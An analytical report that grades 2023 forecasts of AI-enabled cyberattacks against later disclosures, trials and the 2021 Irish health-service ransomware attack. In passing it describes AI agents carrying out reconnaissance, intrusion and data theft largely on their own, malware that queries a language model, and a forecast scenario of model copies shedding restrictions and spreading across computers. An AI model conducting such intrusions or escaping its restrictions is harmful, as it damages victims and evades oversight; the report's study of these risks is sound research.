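# Checking 2023 predictions of AI-enabled cyberattacks against later evidence

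## Generative AI, the stages of a cyberattack and the idea of uplift

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. Large language models, which write both prose and programs, matter most for computer security. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on such a model, to the public in November 2022. During 2023, governments, security firms and technology managers forecast how these models would help people break into computers. AI labs, security firms and governments have since published disclosures, which are accounts of what attackers did with AI. As of December 2026, there are enough disclosures to check the forecasts. Checking them requires knowing how an intrusion works and what counts as help from AI.

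### An ordinary intrusion, stage by stage

Security analysts usually describe an attack as a chain of stages. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", such as stealing data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies this chain to more than 12,000 recorded attempts by attackers to use AI. A later model has 18 stages, and Microsoft points out that real attackers don't always follow every stage. The chain is still useful because AI could help attackers a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at the next.

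The 2021 attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) is a good example because it happened before ChatGPT existed and the HSE published an unusually full account of it, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The HSE runs the country's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices.

Attackers normally begin with reconnaissance, researching the target to find a way in. There was little sign of this in Ireland, and PwC remarked that a more sophisticated attacker might have gathered intelligence beforehand. A language model can plausibly help by summarising public information about an organisation's staff and systems, or by explaining published software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues list examples of attackers trying both.

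The attacker next needs to gain access. On 16 March 2021 an HSE employee received a phishing email, a message written to trick its reader, with a malicious Excel file attached. The employee opened the file two days later. Tricking people into giving access or money is called social engineering, and it is the most obvious use for a language model, which can write the lure in any language, tailor it to the recipient and answer replies. Attackers also have other ways to get in. Conti, the ransomware group behind the Irish attack, also used phone calls, fake software and known flaws in internet-facing systems, according to *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a briefing by the US health department (HHS).

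Opening the file installed malware, or malicious software. By 23 March the attacker had ensured that they would keep access if the machine restarted. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus program detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but it was in monitoring mode and blocked nothing. Later the attacker probably got into one hospital with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was already known, but the hospital had not patched it. A model that writes code might produce malware, disguise existing malware from antivirus programs, or turn the published description of a flaw into a working exploit. It might even find a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. The HSE's attacker apparently needed nothing of the kind, as PwC found that the attack used "relatively well-known techniques and software".

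Investigators found no significant activity in the five weeks after that. On 7 May the attacker took over HSE servers for the first time, using accounts with high privileges, and by 12 May had reached seven hospitals. Spreading from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and it was easy here because the HSE's network had few internal barriers. To help at this stage, a model would have to repeatedly interpret what the intruder sees on machines that nobody has described to it in advance and propose the next step, which is much harder than writing an email.

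On 12 and 13 May the attacker browsed folders, bundled files into archives and opened a file-sharing website. HHS put the stolen data at 700 gigabytes. A model that summarises documents could help an attacker pick out the valuable ones without reading them all.

The last stage was extortion. At about one in the morning on 14 May, the attackers ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. They also wanted money for not publishing the data they had stolen. HSE management estimated that the ransomware encrypted 80% of the organisation's IT environment. Many hospitals cancelled outpatient appointments, and staff went back to pen and paper. The HSE and the government refused to pay. The attackers released the key after six days anyway, but recovery took until September. A model could translate the ransom demand or help negotiate, but the encryption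 does not need one.

### Capability, use and uplift

If the attackers in the Irish case had used a chatbot to write the phishing email, a security firm could truthfully have reported an AI-enabled attack on a national health service. But the hospitals would have been no worse off, because the attackers wrote an effective email without one.

This example shows the difference between capability, use and uplift, which forecasts often blur. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Use is what attackers ask it to do. Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it, and for victims it is the harm that would not otherwise have happened. Rodriguez and colleagues divide uplift into capability uplift, which lets an attacker do something that used to be too difficult, and throughput uplift, which lets an attacker do the same things faster or to more victims.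 Forecasts of more attacks therefore need different evidence from forecasts of cleverer attacks.

Capability is the easiest to measure. Researchers commonly test models with "capture the flag" exercises, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Scores have since risen steeply. The British government's AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have improved faster than that. These results come from tests and do not show that any criminal has used a model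 to do the same to a company.

The best evidence of how attackers use AI comes from the firms that run the models, because they can see what people type. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so these shares may not hold for attackers in general. People who asked Claude for malware also may not have deployed it.

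Uplift is the hardest of the three, since it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Real attacks rarely allow that comparison, but experiments can. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the research organisation RAND with 157 people, half of whom had access to leading AI models of 2025. The differences on complete attack chains were mostly statistically insignificant, meaning that the researchers could not distinguish them from chance. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, and 5 points higher for technically trained participants with AI than for those without it. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. An earlier experiment, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*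 (2024), also found no significant gain for novices or experts. These results do not rule out an effect, and an 18-point gain would matter a good deal if it were real.

A later experiment, with people who already had experience, came out very differently. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. They paired participants by experience and gave one of each pair an AI coding agent. After eight hours, 13 of the 20 people with AI had found weaknesses in the internal network, against 3 of the 20 without. The same agent working alone scored higher than the average unaided human and yet never got into the internal network at all, so a good score can hide a failure at the stage that matters most. (The best individual score in the whole study belonged to someone without AI.)

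Even these experiments measure only what people achieve on a practice network, not the harm a real attack would do. A real victim may notice the intruder, as two organisations in Ireland did in time to stop the ransomware.

### Adviser, component and agent

The model's role in the attack also matters. The simplest role is adviser, in which a person asks a chatbot for an email, an explanation or a script, then carries out the attack by hand. The person has to understand the answer, notice when it is wrong and type in the next command.

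Malware can also query a language model while running on the victim's machine. Google Cloud describes a program called PROMPTSTEAL, which poses as an image generator while it queries a model for commands to find and steal documents. Google's analysts saw APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it in June 2025. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) presented it as part of a shift from using AI as a productivity aid to using it inside malware in active operations. The technique is new, but that alone doesn't make it uplift, because programs could already steal documents without a language model.

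An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps by itself. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an agent did reconnaissance, broke into systems, moved through networks and took data out, deciding many of the steps as it went. Guru and colleagues found the campaign's list of techniques comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and concluded that the attackers stood out for how they had chained the techniques together. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described several campaigns in which agents automated intrusions with standard tools.

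A follow-up to the RAND trial illustrates how much difference an agent makes. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour with simple instructions and little supervision, for less than $20 in total. The models had also improved since the RAND trial, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent instead of an adviser. Still, a forecaster who considered only chatbot advice could have predicted its effect correctly while badly misjudging the effect of AI as a whole.

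However, attackers who use an agent don't necessarily let it run the attack. Four in five of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, and most of their users wanted help with preparation. The public catalogue *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 with stated or suspected AI use. In 197 of them the AI assisted a human, in 67 it was semi-autonomous and in 25 it ran on its own. The catalogue includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and an attack by an agent is presumably more likely to be reported than a phishing email written with AI.

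### Kinds of threat actor

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts threat actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The top tier contains the most capable state services, which have plenty of money and experts in both AI and hacking. The middle tier contains other capable states, companies that sell hacking to states, and organised crime. The lowest tier contains less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who attack for a political or social cause.

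The same model can help some of these groups much more than others. It may save time for a state service that already employs people who write exploits, and it might let a novice do something for the first time. But novices can sometimes already get tools from other criminals. Conti ran what HHS calls "ransomware-as-a-service", a business in which a skilled group supplies the malware and others use it for a share of the takings. Where a beginner could already rent good tools, AI counts as uplift only if it is more useful than those tools.

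### The starting point in early 2023

The forecasters of 2023 were working with far weaker models. The strongest one available to the public was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports what outside security experts found when they assessed it. GPT-4 drafted realistic phishing messages when given background on a target, and it could explain some flaws in source code if the code fit in its context window. It was poor at building exploits, and OpenAI found it no better than existing tools for reconnaissance or navigating a network. It also made things up, which is a bigger problem in a long chain of commands than in a phishing email.

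Agents existed only as experiments. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI, connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. One of the tasks was to phish a particular person. The centre found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help, but the centre did not have the final version and could not train the model further for the job.

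In 2023 it was reasonable to expect AI to help with phishing, but predicting much beyond that required a guess about how fast the models would improve. Some forecasters attached probabilities to their guesses, which can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If someone calls ten events 80% likely and eight of them happen, the calibration is good. If all ten happen, the forecaster was too cautious, despite picking the right side every time. The Brier score measures the gap between stated probabilities and outcomes as a single number. A check should also consider each forecast's deadline and the reasons given for it. Someone who wrote in 2023 that agents would not carry out intrusions within two years could be right at the deadline and still look wrong a year later.

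## What was forecast in 2023, by whom and for what reasons

### First reactions, January to March 2023

The earliest forecasts came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when almost the only evidence was what hackers were posting on forums. Check Point, a company that sells firewalls and other security products, looked through several large forums and published its findings on 6 January 2023. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes one user who shared a simple program, written with ChatGPT, that copied common types of file from a computer and uploaded them. Another user traded in stolen databases but seemed to have little technical skill, and ChatGPT helped him finish the first script he ever wrote. The script encrypted files, and Check Point Research thought someone could turn it into ransomware by fixing its errors.

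Check Point Research admitted that these tools were basic but thought it "only a matter of time" before more sophisticated threat actors made better use of AI. It gave no date, and it said it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite tool of criminals. Four days later, in *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) commented on the encryption script. He didn't think much of the code but expected the technology to improve, and he cared most that it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities.

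A survey from the same month came closer to a testable forecast. BlackBerry, by then a seller of security software, questioned 1,500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in North America, Australia and the UK. According to BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent*, 51% predicted a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" in less than a year, and 78% predicted one within two years. The survey also found that 71% believed states might already be using ChatGPT for malicious purposes. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A manager who thought such an attack slightly more likely than not would have given the same answer as one who was sure of it.

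BlackBerry reported how the managers thought attackers might use the chatbot, but not why they chose those dates. 53% named more believable phishing emails, 49% help for inexperienced hackers who wanted to learn, 48% new malware and 46% more sophisticated attacks. Shishir Singh, the company's chief technology officer, considered the worries valid because people with bad intentions were already trying ChatGPT, and he expected hackers to get much better at using it during 2023. He also argued that companies needed AI-driven defences, which BlackBerry sold, and said that 82% of respondents would consider investing in them within two years.

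Europol, the European Union's police agency, had nothing to sell and was at least as worried. Its *ChatGPT* (2023), dated 27 March, summarises workshops in which Europol specialists in areas including cybercrime, organised crime and terrorism explored how criminals could abuse the chatbot. They used GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version. When GPT-4 came out, they checked it too and found that every criminal use they had identified still worked, in some cases better.

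Europol considered ChatGPT extremely useful for phishing and online fraud. Bad spelling and grammar had given away many scams, but criminals with only basic English could now convincingly impersonate a bank or a boss, faster and on a much larger scale. Europol expected such messages to become even harder to tell from human writing. ChatGPT could already write basic malicious tools for people without technical knowledge, and Europol thought more advanced users might refine or even automate sophisticated methods. It called the outlook "grim" because it considered improvements in the coming years "inevitable". It thought "dark LLMs", chatbots without safeguards, might become a key criminal business model. Europol gave no timeframe more specific than "the near future" or "the coming years" for any of these forecasts.

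Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT told its users was already on the internet. It argued that a chatbot that answers follow-up questions gets a beginner to the useful parts much sooner, and it counted this among the technology's greatest effects. The evidence that criminals were already using ChatGPT this way was weaker. To support its statement that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, Europol cited a Check Point post from December 2022, in which Check Point's own researchers had got the model to produce each part of an attack. The post showed that the model could be used this way, but not that criminals had done so. In May, Europol sent the report to national delegations at the Council of the European Union, so it reached governments as well as police forces.

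### Crowd forecasts and AI researchers

On the forecasting website Metaculus, users answer public questions with probabilities or dates, and the site combines their answers. *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have…* (2023) opened on 14 May and concerned the first report that somebody had used such a system to do significant harm in the real world. Auto-GPT was an early experimental agent built on GPT-4. When the question closed on 10 June, the median answer of the 43 forecasters was 5 May 2024. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 30 November 2023 to 13 January 2025, with a 4.3% chance that it would not happen by the end of 2026. These forecasters therefore expected harm from agents quite soon, though "harm" included much more than cyberattacks.

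Other questions opened in 2023 but stayed open until the end of 2024, and the figures now shown are their closing forecasts. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely…*, by the Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked on 23 May whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Its 84 forecasters ended at 0.5%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some…* (2023) opened on 28 September, drew 132 forecasters and ended at 0.4%. Both questions resolved No.

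The second of these had a fairly low bar. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a copy on a site where people bet with play money, sets out the conditions. The attack had to kill at least one person, do at least $10 million of damage, or leave a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million unable to carry on its basic functions. (By that standard the attack on Ireland's health service would have counted easily, had a language model played an important part in it.)

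A figure of 0.4% with almost no time left doesn't show what people thought in September 2023. Even a year later, opinion was much less settled. In September 2024 the copy on Manifold stood at 30%, while traders in a small market there gave 16% to large-scale hacking in which a language model did most of the technical work. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed to…*, another question about AI cyberattacks before 2025, stood at 5% that October. Crowd forecasts also come without reasons, so we can score them but can't learn much from how they went right or wrong.

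On 7 June 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the leading language model of 2030 would be superhuman at hacking. He thought most people underestimate progress in a fast-moving field because they start from the current model and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He instead measured how quickly models had been improving and extended the trend, allowing for possible slowdowns such as a shortage of training text.

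Steinhardt expected hacking ability to rise with general programming ability. He also argued that a model can search a large body of code for flaws more thoroughly than people can. Hacking also suited machines because it is easy to check whether an exploit works, so a model could practise on open-source software before attacking a real target. He estimated that the organisation that trained the 2030 model would have enough computing power to run it for the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human work, at about five times human speed. An attacker with such a model could attack many targets at once.

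Steinhardt thought the main bottleneck would be autonomy. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens, the short pieces of text they read and write. His "very rough" guess was that the 2030 model would manage several days' worth of human work before somebody had to reset or steer it. He called the forecast as a whole his median bet and warned that it could be wrong.

Five months later, Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023) described specific catastrophes that these abilities could lead to. In one scenario, a government uses AI for a cyberattack on a limited target, as North Korea did without AI against Sony Pictures in 2014. Some copies of the model lose their restrictions and spread to much of the world's computers and phones. He gave each scenario a probability between 3% and 20% that "something like it" was possible, assuming a model even more capable than the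 one he had forecast for 2030. The details were harder to work out than he had expected. For instance, systems engineers told him that a large model would run about a thousand times less efficiently on hacked home computers than on specialised hardware. This difficulty moderately lowered his estimate of catastrophic risk, but he didn't withdraw his forecast of superhuman hacking.

### Mandiant's sceptical view

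Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them, so it had better evidence than most forecasters about what attackers were doing. In *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, published on 17 August 2023, its analysts Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023) drew on public reports and Mandiant's own observations since 2019. They found that the use of AI in intrusions was limited and mostly for social engineering, and judged that it "may remain so in the near term", a period they didn't define.

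Mandiant had seen some signs that attackers were interested in AI. The North Korean espionage group APT43 had apparently logged on to widely available language models, though Mandiant couldn't establish why. Criminals were advertising language-model services and AI-written code on underground forums, and some fraudsters had used manipulated video and voices to get companies to send them money.

Cantos and colleagues were more concerned about the longer term. They thought generative AI could significantly strengthen attackers with limited resources and skills, much as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike had done. These toolkits package break-in techniques for security testers, but criminals use them too. The comparison implies a considerable effect that comes from spreading existing methods to more people. The analysts also expected attackers to make more use of language models for malware. They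 had read that a person had to correct the models' mistakes, but thought the help would still be valuable to skilled developers and might let unskilled people write malware. On phishing, they reasoned much as Europol did that an attacker no longer needs to know the victim's language to write it well.

Sandra Joyce, the head of Mandiant Intelligence, said in Dark Reading's *Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now* (2023) that, as far as Mandiant knew, AI had not played "even a minor role" in any incident it had responded to. Mandiant could have missed some cases, because the recipient of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a machine wrote it. Joyce's statement also covers only incidents that Mandiant handled, so it doesn't contradict her analysts' evidence of fraud with fake voices.

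In ITPro's *Mandiant says generative AI will empower new breed of information operations*, Mandiant's John Hultquist complained that many estimates of how attackers would use AI were "speculative and not grounded in observation". ITPro also cited Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences. Darktrace had reported a 135% rise in "novel social engineering" in the first two months of 2023 and linked it to attackers' adoption of language models. Other security experts had told ITPro that convincing voice-based phishing would become a serious threat "within months".

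Mandiant was not a neutral observer either, since its owner, Google, sells AI to defenders. Cantos and colleagues ended with a note on how Mandiant's defenders were using generative AI, and Joyce stressed that defenders were gaining more from AI than attackers. That may well have been true, but it also suited Google's commercial interests.

### The British government's paper of October 2023

The British government published a much broader forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It draws on research, expert opinion and public sources, and on intelligence assessments that outsiders can't inspect. It uses the official probability yardstick, on which "unlikely", for example, means 25–35%. The government last updated the page in April 2025.

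On cyberattacks and online crime, they forecast that:

- generative AI would almost certainly enable less sophisticated threat actors to carry out attacks that had been beyond them;
- criminals' use of it would "highly likely" make scams, fraud, impersonation, ransomware, data harvesting and voice cloning more frequent and more sophisticated;
- criminals would be "less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware";
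- generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025";
- it was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats.

The forecast that novel malware was less likely does not specify a comparison. The preceding sentence is about scams, ransomware and other threats, so the comparison is presumably with those. The time horizon also varies. Most of the forecasts run "to 2025" or "by 2025", but in one place the statement about amplifying existing risks covers "the next 18 months", which would end around April 2025.

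The government expected more attacks mainly because generative AI was becoming easier to access. The technology was spreading quickly, and open-source models, which people can download and run themselves, often lacked effective safeguards. The government thought these models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025, but it still expected them to improve. It also expected criminals to adopt generative AI about as quickly as everyone else, with a few innovative groups adopting it sooner. It predicted that criminals would use AI to tailor phishing and copy existing malware, making intrusions faster, larger and more effective.

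The government's case against full automation was that the necessary techniques were immature. Experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection lagged well behind those in phishing. The government thought a slowdown in AI progress before 2025 was unlikely and the release of larger, better models almost certain, but it was unsure how much this would improve practical applications in so short a time.

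The government also considered it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, because experts had already underestimated progress in generative AI since 2020, nobody agreed on how to measure what models could do, and governments would probably not have full insight into what companies were developing. This forecast is sensible, but it would be very hard to prove wrong.

### Predictions for 2024

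Security companies publish predictions every winter, and generative AI dominated those for 2024. Abnormal Security, which sells AI-based email protection, was among the most alarmed. Hill's *Defensive AI, Deepfakes, and the Rise of AGI* (2023) collected predictions from the company's staff on 30 November 2023. Mike Britton, its chief information security officer, expected "exponential growth" in 2024 because even unskilled attackers could now write phishing emails more quickly and convincingly. A colleague predicted more voice phishing and more fake audio and video calls. Evan Reiser, the chief executive, expected AI that could learn any intellectual task to arrive within five years. The article closes by saying that defenders must use AI to fight AI.

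Michael Mumcuoglu, who ran the security company CardinalOps, expected disillusionment with AI instead. In *2024 Predictions from Michael Mumcuoglu, CEO and Co-founder, CardinalOps* (Mumcuoglu, 2023), he accepted that generative AI could increase the number of attacks, but thought poor quality would continue to limit the effectiveness of phishing, ransomware and attempts to knock websites offline. He gave little argument for this beyond his view that excitement about AI had exceeded its practical uses for both defenders and attackers.

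In its *2023 Review* that December, Trend Micro, another security company, looked back at the predictions for 2023 and concluded that the dramatic new kinds of threat some people had feared had not arrived. It argued that they shouldn't have been expected, because "generative AI isn't actually creative". On this view, a model only recombines its training data, which limits what it can invent for criminals. Trend Micro did think that AI had strengthened phishing and would continue to cause trouble there. Like Abnormal Security, it also thought that AI let criminals with limited skills mount effective attacks.

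Companies that sold security products or services made both alarmed and sceptical forecasts. Check Point, BlackBerry, Darktrace and Abnormal Security all warned of threats that their own products addressed, while Mandiant, CardinalOps and Trend Micro played down at least part of the threat. Scepticism can also serve a company's interests. CardinalOps sells software that checks how well an organisation's existing defences detect attacks, and Mumcuoglu predicted that companies would need to take stock of their existing security controls. Europol, the British government and academic researchers had no such products to sell, but they may have had other reasons to lean towards warnings, since the public is usually harder on an agency that missed a threat than on one that overstated it.

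The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* in December 2023. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues interviewed more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society for it. They thought generative AI would mostly amplify existing risks. Because it reduced the need for specialist knowledge, less able users could try techniques that were new to them and improve step by step. They also noted reservations about this, as some models couldn't write attack code directly and attackers would have to spend time correcting the output.

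The experts agreed most clearly about fraud. Fraudsters had always had to choose between a few careful scams and many crude ones, and had usually chosen volume despite the low success rate. Generative AI could increase both volume and success rate, and agents might "soon" automate the attempts. The experts agreed less about cloned voices. Some considered the technical problem solved, while others thought a fake voice would deceive a person in distress but not someone listening critically.

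Janjeva and colleagues were unsure whether AI would ever produce types of attack that even the best hackers had not thought of. They regarded this as the most serious concern in the long run, but put no date or probability on it. They also noted that security services can't rely on a tool that often makes mistakes, whereas an attacker whose AI-written malware fails loses very little and can try again. Trend Micro's argument about AI's limitations leaves out this difference.

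### The NCSC assessment of January 2024

The NCSC published the most detailed forecast of the period on 24 January 2024. It is included here because it was written only weeks after 2023 ended and made predictions for each kind of attacker at each stage of an attack, which nobody had published in 2023. The NCSC, which sells no products, combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources.

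Their main judgement was that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. They expected this to come from improvements to existing methods and to vary considerably between attackers, as their table shows. The table's ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone means more than "moderate uplift".

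| Threat actor | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised cybercrime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
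| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering. Models could already hold a convincing conversation with a victim and write documents without the mistakes that reveal phishing. The NCSC predicted that in the period to 2025, even people who knew a lot about security would find it difficult to tell whether an email or password reset request was genuine. It also considered AI likely to add to the global ransomware threat, because ransomware groups often get their first access through phishing.

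The NCSC expected AI to make attackers better at exfiltration, which means getting stolen data out, because models can summarise documents quickly. It also expected attackers to identify vulnerable devices faster, which would leave defenders even less time to install a security update before somebody exploited the flaw it fixes.

It was much more cautious about malware, exploits, the search for software flaws and lateral movement. It predicted that AI would make existing techniques in these areas more efficient, but that human expertise would remain essential in the near term. The text and the table are not quite consistent about who would benefit. According to the text, any limited uplift in these areas would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. In the table, however, novices get moderate uplift in tools, and organised criminals only minimal uplift. The words "from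 low base" may partly explain the higher rating for novices, because a small absolute improvement is large for someone who starts with almost nothing, but they don't explain how novices could benefit at all if the uplift is limited to capable attackers.

The NCSC thought advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" and highly likely to remain restricted to well-resourced actors, mainly because of the data such uses required. It thought a model could generate malware that evades security filters only if it had been trained on high-quality examples of exploits. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states already held enough malware to train such a model. Other attackers mostly lacked the data, and advanced uses also required money, equipment, time and people who understood both AI and hacking.

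The NCSC did not expect these barriers to last. Attackers who stole more data would have more to train their models on. For simple operations such as targeted phishing, criminals could already use publicly available models instead of building their own. The NCSC was also almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, just as they already rented out ransomware.

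The assessment thus describes two ways AI could make things worse, by enabling more attacks by beginners or better attacks by experts. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) makes the same distinction. DFRLab thought that help for less sophisticated actors could lead to more opportunistic crime, and treated help for state-backed groups separately. The study, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that does not sell cyber defences, appeared three weeks after the assessment and also goes through an attack phase by phase. It includes an experiment from June 2023 in which people with different amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games, using either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources.

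The NCSC said that more numerous, more complex and more damaging operations would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a weak test on its own, since attacks can increase for many other reasons. The NCSC also expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the effect, but did not estimate how much.

The NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years for its whole forecast. It used "transformative AI" to mean an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as one that learns to surpass people in most intellectual tasks. It advised readers to keep the assumption under review because a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits, two of the areas where it otherwise expected human expertise to remain decisive.

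## Turning the forecasts into claims that can be graded

Few of these forecasters wrote with a later check in mind, and anyone grading them in December 2026 already knows a good deal about what happened. That knowledge can lead a grader to read a vague sentence too generously or too harshly without noticing. The safest procedure is to decide each forecast's deadline and what evidence would count from its wording alone, before looking at the attacks.

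### Rules for grading

Researchers who study intelligence analysis have dealt with this problem before. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tested a method on 14 documents, mostly about Iran, Iraq, Sudan and South Africa. They first extracted the predicted events, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out any event that depended on another. Several readers then estimated how probable the document made each event sound, setting aside their own beliefs. Where a document gave no clear period, the researchers set one. Finally, people who had not seen the documents judged whether each event had happened. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) also asked experienced analysts to turn vague wording into numbers, for 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence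 reports.

Judging the outcomes was difficult. When two judges in Lehner and colleagues' study both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time. For example, judges disagreed about whether Turkey had eliminated a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq between 2007 and 2009.

People who write forecasting questions professionally have similar trouble. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They built an AI system that writes such questions and had an expert check 100 of them. Three needed annulling, two because the sources the question accepted didn't publish the necessary data. A test for a forecast about cyberattacks should likewise depend on information that AI labs, security firms or governments publish.

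Hindsight is harder to remove. Lehner and colleagues had readers estimate the probabilities meant by words such as "likely" in forecasts. Readers who did this years after the events made the forecasts look no more accurate than readers who did it beforehand. This is mildly reassuring, but a grader who also chooses the deadline has more room to favour one side. The grader should say where another natural reading would change a verdict.

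Each claim gets two verdicts. One applies at the forecast's own deadline, and the other as of December 2026, as if the forecaster had had until then. In both cases the date of the attack matters, not the date on which somebody reported it, because disclosures often appear months later. The verdict words are:

- right, if the evidence meets the whole test;
- partly right, if it meets only part of the test, or if things moved in the predicted direction but clearly less than predicted;
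- wrong, if the evidence contradicts the claim, or if people who would have noticed the predicted event looked and found nothing;
- impossible to judge, if the evidence would look much the same whether or not the claim was true.

A prediction that something would not happen is graded "right" if no credible case has appeared and someone was in a position to notice one. The verdicts ignore probabilities, which are scored separately. A forecaster who called an event unlikely is therefore graded "wrong" if it happened, even though they allowed for the possibility.

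The NCSC's forecast assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI. That assumption doesn't change the verdicts either, because organisations that planned their defences around the forecast would have suffered the attacks with or without a breakthrough.

### The probability yardstick

The two British government forecasts are the easiest to turn into numbers, because both use the official probability yardstick:

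| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s. The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy (Defence Intelligence, 2023). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) similarly explains that assessments use words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

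Without a yardstick, people interpret the same probability words very differently. In a large online quiz described in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers of any phrase. The British papers avoid this problem wherever they keep to the official terms. When a calculation needs a single number, the midpoint of a term's range is adequate, so "unlikely" becomes 30%.

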